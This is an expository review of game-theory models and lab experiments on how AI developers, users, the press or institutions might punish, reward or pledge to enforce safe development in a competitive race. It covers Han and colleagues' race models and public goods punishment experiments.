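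Hilbe and Traulsen attribute this result to the assumption that players are anonymous. When nobody cooperates, a policy of punishing cooperators doesn't affect a player's payoff and can spread by chance. In their own model, opportunists refuse to help anyone they know to punish cooperators, so such a policy lowers a player's payoff once reputations matter. They therefore question Boyd and Richerson's finding that punishment can stabilize almost any behavior, since people have a reason to stop punishing conduct that benefits them.

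Competition between companies complicates this answer because the model has no equivalent of market share. A competitor's safe release spares a developer some harm, but a successful release may also take the developer's customers.

The small number of firms is another problem. When players copy whoever earns more, a player can get ahead by damaging everyone else. Hilbe and Traulsen found that players evolve to punish cooperators and defectors alike, which researchers call spite, if the fine is greater than the cost of punishing multiplied by the number of other players. In the developers' example, the fine of 8 exceeds 1 × 5. Sanctioning any competitor lowers a developer's own payoff by 1 and the average payoff of its five competitors by 1.6, so the developer gains relative to them. But spite requires considerable anonymity, and it disappears if retaliation makes punishing as costly as being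 punished.

Antisocial punishment has a free-rider problem of its own. A defector that punishes cooperators gives up some of its payoff, while other defectors benefit without punishing. Szolnoki and Perc (2017), in *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, showed that this free-riding can help enforcers. They placed players on a square grid, in overlapping groups of five, and let both cooperators and defectors either punish the other side or not.

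In the model, the returns from cooperating were too low for cooperators to survive by clustering alone. If everyone punished the other side, cooperators always died out. But when non-punishers were present, cooperators who punished could take over the whole grid. Defectors who didn't punish formed a thin layer around clusters of these cooperators and kept the punishing defectors away, and the cooperators could then expand into that layer.

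The outcome depended on the cost of punishing relative to the fine. When the cost was low, antisocial punishers could still prevent cooperation. When it was higher, the layer formed and enforcers won, but when it was too high, defectors won. In one run with a maximum cost of 0.36 and a maximum fine of 0.8, enforcers almost disappeared before a small cluster began to grow and they won.

This protection depends on players having a few lasting neighbors. In a well-mixed population with the same returns, all cooperators died out. With six developers in one market, passive competitors cannot form a layer that keeps an aggressive developer away from the enforcers. The models only assume that such aggression is possible, so experiments on antisocial punishment among people are needed to determine how likely it is.

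### False accusations

Even developers that want to punish only unsafe releases will sometimes accuse the wrong competitor. Suppose an unsafe release draws a sanction with probability *d* and a safe one with probability *f*. Releasing safely then lowers the expected loss from sanctions by only 8(*d* − *f*). This reduction has to exceed 6, so *d* − *f* must be more than 0.75. If developers catch every unsafe release, they have to keep false accusations below 25% of safe releases, and if they catch only 85%, the limit falls to 10%.

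False accusations also add substantially to the enforcer's costs, even at a low rate, because safe releases are much more common than unsafe ones. If each developer makes a mistake in 10% of periods, the other five developers release safely 4.5 times per period on average. An enforcer that wrongly sanctions a tenth of these releases spends an extra 0.45 per period, almost as much as it spends on genuine violations.

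Reputation might lead to more false accusations. *How reputation does (and does not) drive people to punish without looking* discusses the argument that people who want to seem as appalled as others in their group punish without checking the facts. A developer that wants credit for exposing an unsafe release first has a similar reason to publish before repeating its tests.

Observers can also be wrong about the enforcer. Hilbe and Traulsen simulated this with donors who had some information about 30% of recipients. When fewer than about 10% of reputations were wrong, recipients mostly punished only refusals to donate. As errors became much more common, a reputation stopped being a credible warning and defectors took over.

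### When users and the press do the punishing

In recent models of AI developers' reputations, parties other than the developers do the punishing. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* models a user who meets one developer at a time and decides whether to adopt its product. Some users always adopt and some never do. Others follow either a reliable news source, at a cost, or a free one whose recommendations are random. The penalty for an unsafe product is losing the users who believe a negative report about it.

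In one set of runs, a developer gained 0.4 from each adoption, and safety reduced its payoff by 0.2. If all users followed the reliable source, an unsafe developer would still win the users who received a wrong report. With these payoffs, safety would be worthwhile only if the source were right more than 75% of the time.

Users also need a reason to keep paying for reports. They gained 0.4 from a safe product, lost 0.8 from an unsafe one and paid 0.05 for reports that were 90% accurate. With these values, following the reliable source was better than always adopting the product only if more than about 12% of developers were unsafe. If nearly all developers are safe, users stop paying for reports, and unsafe development becomes profitable again. The simulations showed this cycle. Safe development could survive if safety cost less than about 0.25 and reports cost less than about 0.35.

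The outcome also depended on the starting mix. In the same runs, the cycle continued when half the developers started out safe, but when only 45% did, all developers became unsafe and users stopped adopting. Across more than a million starting mixes, with slightly different values, 38.6% ended in this collapse. In smaller simulated populations, occasional random changes of strategy let users and developers escape it.

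*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models repeated interactions between users and developers. It defines trust as checking a developer less often. Users can always adopt, never adopt, or check the developer and stop adopting after an unsafe release. They can also reduce their checks after several safe or several unsafe rounds in a row. An outside institution fines unsafe developers.

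In one set of runs, a developer earned 4 from each adoption, developing safely cost 0.5, and the fine for unsafe development was 0.1. Over ten rounds, a safe developer earned 3.5 per round. An unsafe one earned 3.9 per round from a user who never checked, but averaged only 0.39 from a user who checked every round and so dropped it after the first. When checking was cheap, all developers soon became safe even with this small fine. When each check cost 0.5, users and developers went through cycles of trust and unsafe development.

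If users trust unconditionally, developers stay safe only when the fine exceeds the cost of safety. Strategies with fewer checks after a good record do best when a check costs less than about 0.2. An outcome in which all users refuse to adopt and all developers are unsafe is also stable whenever unsafe products harm users.

Neither model includes a developer that sanctions another, so neither solves the second-order free-rider problem among developers. Users in these models protect themselves by checking, and they avoid a loss when they refuse an unsafe product. A competitor could make checking easier by publishing reliable tests, but it would need some other benefit to justify the work. The models also assume that an unsafe product harms only its users. Users have much less reason to refuse a useful product whose risks fall mainly on others.

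## Models of punishment in an AI development race

In most of the models so far, developers meet repeatedly for similar stakes, so one that punishes another can recover its losses later. That may not be possible in a race, where coming first is worth far more than anything a developer earns along the way. A developer that slows down to punish a competitor may lose the race and almost everything at stake.

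Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modeled a race between AI developers in *To regulate or not*. They later added punishment, rewards and pledges to the model.

### How the race works

Two developers compete to dominate a field through AI, and must complete *W* development steps to do so. A safe developer completes one step per round and pays *c* for its precautions. An unsafe one pays nothing and completes *s* steps per round, where *s* is greater than 1. The first to finish wins a prize *B*, which is split equally in a tie. Each round, they also divide a smaller income *b* in proportion to their speeds. A developer that always skips precautions has a probability *p* of a disaster or setback that wipes out its gains.

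The researchers usually set *B* at 10,000, *W* at 100, *s* at 1.5, *b* at 4 and *c* at 1. The prize is then worth 100 per step, so the income of 4 and the cost of 1 hardly matter. The table omits them and shows a developer's average payoff per round.

| | Competitor is safe | Competitor is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | *B*/2*W* = 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe | (1 − *p*)*sB*/*W* = 150(1 − *p*) | (1 − *p*)*sB*/2*W* = 75(1 − *p*) |

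The speed *s* raises the payoffs in the bottom row because an unsafe developer finishes in *W*/*s* rounds and so earns the same prize in less time.

### Where private and common interests conflict

Two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones if *B*/2*W* is greater than (1 − *p*)*sB*/2*W*, which means

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

But safety is risk-dominant only if a safe developer earns more against an even mixture of safe and unsafe competitors. Adding up each row of the table gives the condition *B*/2*W* > (1 − *p*)3*sB*/2*W*, or

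*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

With *s* at 1.5, the two boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range above 0.78 the compliance zone, where developers choose safety and are better off for it. The range below 0.33 is the innovation zone, where they choose to be unsafe and are also better off for it. In the dilemma zone between them, both developers would earn more if both were safe, but imitation leads them to be unsafe.

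At a risk of 0.6, for example, two safe developers earn 50 each and two unsafe ones earn 30 each. A developer that is unsafe while its competitor is safe earns 60, so it gains by skipping precautions whatever the other does. Above a risk of two-thirds, a developer does better to be safe if it is sure its competitor will be. At 0.7, an unsafe developer earns only 45 against a safe one, less than the 50 it would earn by being safe. But safety is the better choice at that risk only if the developer thinks its competitor is more than 82% likely to be safe. In the upper part of the dilemma zone, then, developers need assurance that their competitors will be safe more than they need sanctions.

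More competitors make the conflict worse, since a single unsafe developer is enough to deprive all the safe ones of the prize. For *N* developers the lower boundary stays the same, but the upper one rises to

1 − 1/(*NH*~N~*s*),

where *H*~N~ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. With five developers, the dilemma zone runs from 0.33 to 0.94, and with six, to 0.95. So in a race among six developers with these speeds, almost any substantial risk falls in the dilemma zone.

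The lower boundary depends on measuring payoffs per round. If developers cared about the size of the prize but not how long they took to win it, two unsafe developers would never do better than two safe ones. The innovation zone would disappear, and the dilemma zone for two developers would run from 0 to 0.67.

### When the prize is a long way off

These results apply to a race that developers expect to finish soon. If the prize is so distant that *B*/*W* is much smaller than *b*, developers care mainly about each round's income, and speed matters much less. With the standard values, two safe developers then earn about 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 2(1 − *p*) each, so both do better by being safe only when *p* is above 0.5.

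A developer that starts out safe and then copies its competitor's last move also does better in a long race. In a short race this strategy fails because the one safe round leaves the developer permanently behind. In a long race the lost round hardly matters, and the strategy is risk-dominant over unsafe play at any risk above 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.5, developers may therefore remain safe even though they would earn more by taking risks.

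Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should encourage risk-taking when developers are too cautious. This conclusion depends on their basic model's assumption that a setback hurts only the unsafe developer. When they assumed that a setback would also ruin its competitor, the range in which developers were too cautious disappeared.

The model also includes a probability that others discover unsafe development in a given round, which costs the developer its income for that round. This matters a great deal in a long race but has almost no effect in a short one. Against a safe competitor, an unsafe developer expects 2.4 per round in income and 150 from the prize, before allowing for a setback. A sanction that takes away current revenue, such as a lost customer, would therefore do little to deter a developer that expects to win soon. To deter that developer, a sanction has to slow it down.

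### Adding a developer that punishes

Han and colleagues added a punisher to the short race. This player always plays safe, but once its competitor has played unsafe, it slows the competitor down and gives up some of its own speed. Reporting misconduct or refusing to share research might have this effect.

Suppose the punisher and its target lose the same amount of speed, *a*. The target slows from *s* to *s* − *a* and the punisher from 1 to 1 − *a*. The target has already completed *s* steps in the first round, before the sanction takes effect, and completes the other *W* − *s* at its new speed. As long as *a* is less than *s*, the race lasts

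*r* = 1 + (*W* − *s*)/(*s* − *a*) = (*W* − *a*)/(*s* − *a*)

rounds. The target still wins, because both have lost the same amount of speed and it was faster to begin with. But it now earns (1 − *p*)*B*/*r* per round from the prize, instead of (1 − *p*)*sB*/*W*. The punisher is risk-dominant over the unsafe developer if

*B*/2*W* > (1 − *p*)(*sB*/2*W* + *B*/*r*),

which simplifies to

*p* > 1 − 1/(*s* + 2*W*/*r*).

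Han and colleagues mistakenly print the last term as 2*Wr*; the inequality it comes from gives 2*W*/*r*. The corrected formula also gives the right thresholds at the extremes of *a*. When *a* is 0, *r* is *W*/*s* and the threshold is 1 − 1/(3*s*), the same as without punishment. As *a* approaches *s*, the race becomes endless and the threshold falls to 1 − 1/*s*, so punishment covers the whole dilemma zone.

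| Speed lost by each developer | Punisher's speed | Target's speed | Rounds until the target wins | Punisher is risk-dominant above a risk of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 67 | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 83 | 0.74 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 132 | 0.67 |
| 1.125 | −0.125 | 0.375 | 264 | 0.56 |
| 1.5 or more | Stopped | Stopped | Never | 0.33 |

Punishment helps in this model even when the punisher and its target lose the same amount of speed, whereas in many models of cooperation it works only if it hurts the target much more than the punisher. The punisher is losing the race anyway, so it gives up little by slowing down. When *a* is 0.75, punishing reduces its net income from about 0.6 to 0 per round, which is trivial compared with a half share of a prize worth 100 per round.

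But the table also shows that the sanctions have to be extreme. To bring the threshold down to 0.56, the punisher must lose more speed than it has, which in the model means halting or even undoing its own development. In every row but the last, the offender still wins the whole prize, and the sanction deters it only because a later win is worth less per round. A sanction would not help deter a developer that cared about winning but not about when, unless it stopped that developer completely.

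### Why punishment comes and goes

Punishers do not prevail permanently in this model, because the population can cycle between strategies. When the risk lies in the part of the dilemma zone where punishers are risk-dominant over unsafe developers, punishers are likely to replace a population of unsafe developers. Developers that act safely but do not punish can then replace the punishers by chance, as in Hauert and colleagues' model. Unsafe developers exploit these safe developers and take over again.

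Han and colleagues assume that players try new strategies very rarely, so at most two strategies are present at any time. Their model therefore can't show whether enforcers, safe free-riders and unsafe developers could settle into a stable mix. The frequencies they report are the share of time each strategy is dominant.

### When punishment does harm

A sanction that slows the target more than the punisher is much more effective, and may be too effective. Suppose punishing reduces the punisher's speed by 0.3 and an unsafe developer's by 1. The punisher then moves at 0.7 and the unsafe developer at 0.5, so the punisher overtakes it and wins after about 142 rounds, which is worth 70 per round.

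When the risk is only 0.1, two unsafe developers would earn 67.5 each. A punisher earns more than that by punishing one of them, so punishers spread until everyone is safe and earns 50, about a quarter less than two unsafe developers would earn. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation and warn that it is hard to avoid, since developers may not know how risky a technology is until people use it widely.

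How much this matters depends on whose losses are counted. The model measures social welfare by the developers' payoffs, and the only harm from a disaster is the unsafe developer's lost gains. In the original paper, Han and colleagues also considered disasters that destroy some or all of a safe competitor's payoff, and the boundaries for a short race did not change. But a safe developer racing an unsafe one has already lost the prize, so it has almost no payoff for a disaster to destroy.

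Including harm to the public would lower the risk below which unsafe development is better overall. If a disaster also did as much damage to outsiders as the prize was worth, that limit would fall from 0.33 to 0.17. If the damage were nine times the prize, it would fall to 0.03. Since an unsafe release exposes others to part of the harm, much of what counts as over-regulation in the model could be justified.

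Developers could also use sanctions against safe competitors. A developer that gives up 0.3 to slow a safe competitor by 1 would bring it to a standstill and win 70 per round, compared with 50 for a tie. Han and colleagues mention that developers might slow each other for nefarious reasons, for example through cyberattacks, but their model allows only safe developers to sanction unsafe ones. Without that restriction, the sanctions that best deter unsafe development, which slow the target a lot at little loss to the punisher, would also make antisocial punishment most tempting.

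### Rewarding safe competitors instead

A developer could also help a safe competitor, for instance by sharing knowledge or lending staff. Han and colleagues modeled a rewarder that always plays safe, increases a safe competitor's speed by *g* and gives up *h* of its own. Two rewarders help each other and both move at 1 + *g* − *h*. A rewarder is risk-dominant over an unsafe developer if

*p* > 1 − (1 + *g* − *h*)/(3*s*).

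If a developer loses as much speed by helping a competitor as the competitor gains, the threshold stays at 0.78 and the reward has no effect. Punishment still helps when the punisher loses as much speed as the punished developer. Rewards need to be highly efficient, as in one example where a rewarder gives up 1.5 in speed to add 3 to its competitor's, and the threshold falls to 0.44. Two developers who reward each other then move at 2.5, faster than an unsafe developer. Sharing among safe developers would therefore have to speed them up more than cutting corners would, and few forms of help seem likely to do that.

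Rewarders have a worse free-rider problem than punishers. A safe developer that accepts help without giving any pulls ahead and takes the whole prize. A punisher gives something up only when someone is unsafe, but a rewarder does so whenever its competitor behaves well. Rewarders were therefore rare in the simulations. They still reduced unsafe development, because they could replace unsafe developers, and safe developers could then replace them.

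Punishment reduced unsafe development at least as well as rewards in the dilemma zone, except when rewards were a heavy burden on the giver but had an even larger effect. In populations with both punishers and rewarders, punishers displaced rewarders because they accepted rewards without giving any. But rewards never suppressed risk-taking in the innovation zone. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when the size of the risk is unknown, and strong sanctions when the risk is clearly high.

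### What a third developer changes

In a race between one safe and one unsafe developer, only the safe developer can punish the other, and if its sanction stops the offender from winning, the safe developer wins the prize. Han and colleagues modeled races with more than two developers, but without punishers.

The following calculation extends their model and does not appear in their papers. It adds a second safe developer to the race and keeps the sanction that slows the punisher by 0.3 and the target by 1. It also assumes that the effects of two sanctions add up.

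| | First safe developer's speed | Second safe developer's speed | Unsafe developer's speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody punishes | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | Unsafe developer wins after 67 rounds |
| First safe developer punishes | 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 | Second safe developer wins after 100 rounds |
| Both punish | 0.7 | 0.7 | Stopped | Safe developers tie after 142 rounds |
| Both share the cost of one sanction | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.5 | Safe developers tie after 117 rounds |

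The sanction works, but when only one safe developer punishes, it wins nothing while the other wins 100 per round. If both punish, each earns about 35. A safe developer therefore earns much more by leaving the sanction to the other.

Either developer might still punish the offender, since the two face a volunteer's dilemma. A developer that is certain the other won't punish is slightly better off punishing, because slowing the offender increases its own share of the income from each round from 29% to 32%. But this raises its net income by only 0.13 per round, so it does better to wait if it sees more than about a 1-in-500 chance that the other will punish.

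How much speed the punisher gives up hardly matters here. The winner takes the whole prize, so even a punisher that gave up only 0.01 of its speed would finish just behind the bystander and win nothing. In the six-developer example, by contrast, second-order free-riding becomes less tempting as punishers give up less to impose sanctions.

A head start would rarely help the punisher. It would need a lead of about 30 steps to stop the unsafe developer and still stay ahead of the bystander, but with a lead of more than 33 steps it would beat the unsafe developer without punishing. A developer with no hope of winning gives up less by punishing, but it may also have little power to slow anyone down.

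Threatening a sanction is more useful than imposing one. If the unsafe developer knows that one of its competitors will certainly punish it, it does better to be safe and share the prize three ways, which gives each developer 33 per round. All three developers then benefit, and the enforcer loses nothing. The arrangement is less stable when the third developer is sometimes unsafe by mistake. If that happens in one race in ten, the enforcer averages 30 per round and the bystander averages 40, so developers that copied the more successful one would stop enforcing.

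Much of this depends on the assumption that the winner takes everything. If all three developers instead divided the market in proportion to their speeds, the punisher would profit from its sanction, with its share rising from 29% to 32%. The bystander would still gain more, going from 29% to 45%. Enforcement is therefore easier to sustain if several developers can make good profits at the frontier than if they all believe that only the first will.

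The last row of the table suggests another remedy. If the two safe developers split the cost of a single sanction equally, neither falls behind the other, and each earns about 43 per round. The split has to be exact, because if one pays 0.16 and the other 0.14, the one that paid less wins the whole prize.

### Punishing only broken pledges

Developers could also agree in advance on who may be punished. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers who can sign a pledge to be safe before they race. The pledge takes effect only if both sign, and only a developer that breaks it can be punished. A developer that refuses to sign remains in the race, unlike a player that stays out of a joint project.

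The model has five strategies:

| Strategy | Signs the pledge | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing signatory | Yes | Safe if the other signs, unsafe if not; punishes a broken pledge |
| Non-enforcing signatory | Yes | Safe if the other signs, unsafe if not; never punishes |
| Dishonest signatory | Yes | Always unsafe |
| Safe non-signatory | No | Always safe |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always unsafe |

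A signatory that does not enforce the agreement is a second-order free-rider. The researchers compared this arrangement with unconditional punishment, which allows sanctions against any unsafe developer. They considered an efficient sanction, which slows the punisher by 0.3 and the target by 1, and an inefficient one, which slows both by 1.

| Risk, with *s* at 1.5 | Conduct that gives developers the highest payoff | Efficient sanctions on anyone unsafe | Inefficient sanctions on anyone unsafe | Sanctions only for broken pledges |
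|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe | Safe across much of the range | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Safe | Mostly safe | Unsafe across much of the range | Mostly safe |
| Above 0.78 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

When developers could make pledges, those who openly took risks dominated at low risk. Signatories who enforced the pledge dominated in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and safe developers who didn't sign dominated at higher risks. Han and colleagues conclude that pledges prevent over-regulation without giving up safety where it is needed, so nobody has to know the risk in advance.

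If signing is free, two enforcing signatories earn 50 each. A signatory that meets an open risk-taker also acts unsafely, so each earns 75(1 − *p*), the same as two open risk-takers. Signing is therefore risk-dominant over open risk-taking when 50 is greater than 75(1 − *p*), which means when the risk *p* is above one-third. Developers start to benefit from safety at the same threshold.

The pledge works against open risk-takers without punishing them because it lets each developer make its own safety conditional on the other's before the race begins. Neither has to lose a round finding out whether the other will act safely. Punishment is needed only to stop dishonest signatories from exploiting honest ones. It still has to be effective, because some dishonest signatories survived in the simulations when the sanction was inefficient.

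The results were similar when an outside institution punished broken pledges. Without pledges, institutional punishment again suppressed risk-taking that would have benefited the developers. A weaker penalty caused less over-regulation but also did less to promote safety in the dilemma zone. The institution isn't one of the players, so the model doesn't specify who would pay for it.

### Pledges among six developers

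Han and colleagues studied only pledges between pairs of developers and left larger agreements to later work. In their model, a signatory can be safe with one competitor and unsafe with another, which is impossible for a developer that releases one system to the whole market. If five of six developers signed and the sixth refused, the five would have to either stay safe and probably lose the race or release unsafely themselves.

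According to a footnote in the paper, levels of safety are similar when signatories act safely whether or not the other developer signs. But the appendix captions still describe enforcing signatories as unsafe toward non-signatories, so it isn't clear that the researchers tested this case. Under the payoffs above, an open risk-taker that nobody may punish would earn 150(1 − *p*) against a developer that was always safe. The upper boundary of the dilemma zone would then return to 0.78, its value without a pledge.

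The bystander problem also returns once a pledge has more than two signatories. If one breaks it, each of the others would prefer that someone else impose the sanction. The agreement could solve this by requiring all signatories to share the burden of the sanction, which would keep them level with one another. It could also specify a penalty that a court would enforce. Han and colleagues suggest using legal contracts to bind developers to their promises. An enforcer would then spend money on lawyers instead of slowing its own research, although a judgment might come only after the race was over.

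A pledge has one advantage over ordinary punishment among six firms. Signatories have agreed to both the sanction and the conduct that triggers it, so they should more easily tell a legitimate sanction from an attack on a safe competitor. This doesn't help with a developer that never signed.

### Unequal connections between developers

The race models assume a well-mixed population. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption and places developers in networks, where each races only against those it is connected to. Each developer is either always safe or always unsafe, and none can punish.

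When every developer had the same number of connections, as on a square grid, the results hardly differed from those for a well-mixed population, whether each had four neighbors or eight. Unsafe development was much less common in *scale-free* networks, where a few developers have many connections and most have only a few. This was true at almost every combination of speed and risk, and the effect was stronger if a developer's competitors also tended to compete with one another.

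Cimpeanu and colleagues infer that a regulator might influence a whole industry by concentrating on a few well-connected developers. An enforcer might likewise do more good by sanctioning one central firm than several marginal ones. But the simulations did not include enforcers, so they provide no direct evidence for this.

The simulated populations had between 100 and about 1,000 developers. If six frontier developers all compete in one market, each has five connections, and the network made no difference when connections were equal. The result is more relevant to the wider industry, where some companies compete in many markets and others in only one. A few large developers might set a standard for hundreds of smaller ones, but it is unclear from the model who would restrain the large ones.

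### Why a developer might race and still want common rules

A developer in the race has reason to release unsafely while asking for stricter rules, even though this may look insincere. At a risk of 0.6, it earns 30 per round if both developers are unsafe, 50 if a rule makes both safe, and almost nothing if it alone is safe. So it does best to race while there is no rule and to support a rule that binds both developers. It would earn even more, 60 per round, under a rule that bound only its competitor.

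The same developer should oppose the rule if it thinks the risk is only 0.1, because it would earn 67.5 without the rule and 50 with it. A developer's support for a binding rule might therefore be evidence of how large it thinks the risk is. But a large developer may also support a rule to limit competition. Han and colleagues note the concern that heavy regulation makes it harder for start-ups to compete and leaves a few big companies in control of the market.

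A common rule would also spare developers from having to punish each other, if someone else enforced it and it covered the right conduct. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) shows how a rule can fail by covering the wrong conduct. In its model, one company builds a general-purpose AI system and another adapts it for a particular use. Badly set minimum safety requirements can make the final product less safe, because the first company relies on the safety work the rule demands of the second and does less itself. Better-designed rules made the product safer and left both companies better off.

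## Experiments with people and with language-model agents

The models described so far either assign players a willingness to punish or let one evolve. Experiments can measure that willingness, because participants have to give up real money to punish someone. Most of these experiments use a *public goods game*. In a common version, each of four players receives 20 tokens and chooses how many to put into a joint project. Each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so the contributor ends up 0.6 tokens worse off and the group 0.6 better off. Contributing corresponds to releasing safely, and keeping the tokens corresponds to releasing unsafely.

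### Punishment between strangers

*Altruistic punishment in humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002) reports an experiment in which 240 students played six periods of this game with punishment and six without it. Groups changed every period so that no two players met more than once. After seeing what the others had contributed, a player could give up 1 token to take 3 from someone else. If a punished free-rider contributed more afterwards, only that player's later groups benefited, so punishers never recovered the tokens they gave up.

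About 84% of the students still punished at least once, and about 34% did so more than five times. In nearly three-quarters of cases, an above-average contributor punished a below-average one. Roughly three-quarters of the players contributed at least 15 tokens in the last period with punishment, while roughly three-quarters contributed 5 or fewer in the last period without it.

Punishers paid out of their own earnings. There was second-order free-riding, as about 16% of players never punished and many others left most of the punishing to a more active minority. But most players punished now and then, much like the agents in Krasnow and colleagues' simulation, so there was no clear division between enforcers and free-riders.

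Punishment can raise contributions without making the group richer. Each punishment destroys 4 tokens, 1 of the punisher's and 3 of the target's, while each extra token contributed creates 0.6. One punishment has to raise contributions by almost seven tokens for the group to break even. In *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment*, Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008) noted that in earlier experiments the losses from punishment had outweighed the gains from cooperation. They compared games of 10 and 50 periods and found that punishment clearly raised earnings in the longer game.

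AI developers also expect to interact many times, but if each round were a major release and each developer made one every three months, 50 rounds would take more than twelve years.

The students also risked only small sums, and each decided alone within minutes. Fehr and Gächter attribute much of the punishment to anger at free-riders. A company board would have to justify the cost of punishing to investors and might be much less willing to punish without a return.

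### Punishing those who contribute

Most of the punishment in Fehr and Gächter's experiment hit free-riders. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) showed in *Antisocial punishment across societies* that this isn't true everywhere. They ran the game with 1,120 participants in 16 cities, keeping each group of four together for ten rounds. Punishers again gave up 1 token to take 3 from the target. A punishment counted as antisocial if the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher.

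Players punished free-riders in every city, but punishment of high contributors (antisocial punishment) varied far more. It was rare in Boston and Nottingham but heavy in Athens and Muscat. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 5.7 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston. Antisocial punishment was more common where the rule of law was weaker and where people were more tolerant of offenses such as tax evasion.

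Revenge explains some of the antisocial punishment. Punished free-riders couldn't see who had punished them but could guess that it was a high contributor. Developers will often know who cut them off or published unfavorable test results, so they have less reason to retaliate against every safe competitor. But they also compete for customers, and the experiment can't show how much antisocial punishment that would add.

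At Boston's average contribution, the joint project added about 10.8 tokens per player per round. In Athens it added only about 3.4, and less than one punishment per player per round would have wiped out that gain. Here too, individual players paid to punish, and any of them could leave it to the others. In the low-contribution cities, however, players' choice of whom to punish did more damage than any shortage of punishers.

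### When the target can hit back

*Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008) compared games with no punishment, with punishment, and with punishment followed by a chance to retaliate. In the third version, players were told who had punished them.

Players retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Punishers now risked losing money twice, so more contributors left it to others to punish free-riders, and cooperation broke down. Groups in which players could retaliate earned less than groups that couldn't punish at all.

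In the six-developer example, a one-in-four risk of retaliation raises the expected loss from imposing a sanction from 1 to 3. The sanction is then worthwhile only if it has more than a 75% chance of preventing a later release, compared with 25% if nobody retaliates.

Even that may be too optimistic. Players could avoid punishing anyone they expected to retaliate, so the measured rate of retaliation leaves out cases where fear prevented punishment. Companies can also retaliate later and by other means, such as a lawsuit, whereas players could respond only at a set stage of the game.

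### Choosing to be subject to sanctions

Unlike the players in the experiments above, the 84 people in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006) could choose their rules. Before each of 30 periods, they chose between a group whose members could punish or reward each other after contributing and a group whose members could not. Each group had its own joint project, which multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among the group's members.

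Only about a third of the human players first chose the group with sanctions. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which later repeated the experiment with language models, reports that 92.9% of the human players chose it in the final periods. It also reports that they contributed an average of 18.3 out of 20 tokens and punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave.

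Individual members paid for these punishments from an allowance of 20 tokens per period. Members could leave the punishing to others (second-order free-riding), but as Henrich and Boyd predicted, this became less profitable as contributions rose and fewer people needed punishing. Members of the group with sanctions eventually earned more than those outside it, even after paying for punishment, which drew in the remaining players.

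The result supports the idea that developers might join a safety agreement with penalties if they saw its members doing better. But free-riders in the group without sanctions harmed only each other, whereas an unsafe developer outside an agreement also harms the developers in it. Players could also move between groups for free, and could try out the sanctions for one period and leave.

Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment to maintain the commons*, tested the theory that a fund can replace individual punishers if it also fines people who don't pay into it. Participants could punish free-riders themselves or pay in advance into a fund for a third party to do it. Most chose the fund when it also punished contributors who hadn't paid for enforcement.

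The supporters' choice shows that people will keep paying for enforcement if second-order free-riders, who don't pay for it, face a penalty. It doesn't show that the fund raised earnings, because supporters paid even when there was nobody to punish. The researchers describe the supporters as trapping one another, because the fund, which the others still supported, would fine anyone who stopped paying. The experimenters gave the fund its power to fine, whereas developers would have to grant that power themselves.

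### Answering in kind in an AI race

None of these experiments involved a race, but Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied one in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online to play companies developing a technology, in a game related to Han and colleagues' race model. In each round, two players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each additional round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

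A setback wiped out a player's earnings if that player had won or tied. The risk of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player chose unsafely, up to a ceiling of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers recruited 471 people, and their main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 of them.

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would choose safety more often under the 90% ceiling than under the 60% one, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Unsafe play was almost equally common under the two ceilings. It appears to have been somewhat more common under the 10% ceiling, which the researchers added later, although a caption in the paper says the opposite.

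The ceiling may have mattered so little because even the highest one gave players little reason to avoid a single unsafe choice. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the opponent is always safe. A player who is also always safe earns 59 units. A player who makes one unsafe choice wins the whole prize but takes on only a ninth of the maximum risk, and so expects about 103 units under the 60% ceiling and 99 under the 90% ceiling.

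In exploratory analysis, Fernández Domingos and Han found that the opponent's last move was the best predictor of unsafe play. In the main regressions, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after the opponent had been unsafe. But in the type of regression they had planned in advance, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

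The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter in the fullest regression, so players who were behind were more likely to be unsafe. This effect was not significant in a version that left out players' first choices. It also reversed after a player's own unsafe choice, when being ahead went with slightly more unsafe play.

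Players could not pay to punish an opponent, so the experiment measured only whether they responded to unsafe choices with their own. Doing so increased their expected earnings. In the nine-round example with a 90% ceiling, a safe player whose opponent has made one unsafe choice loses the race and earns 8.6 units, but by making one unsafe choice in return, that player ties and expects to earn 54. People's readiness to match an unsafe choice is therefore weak evidence of whether they would pay to enforce safety.

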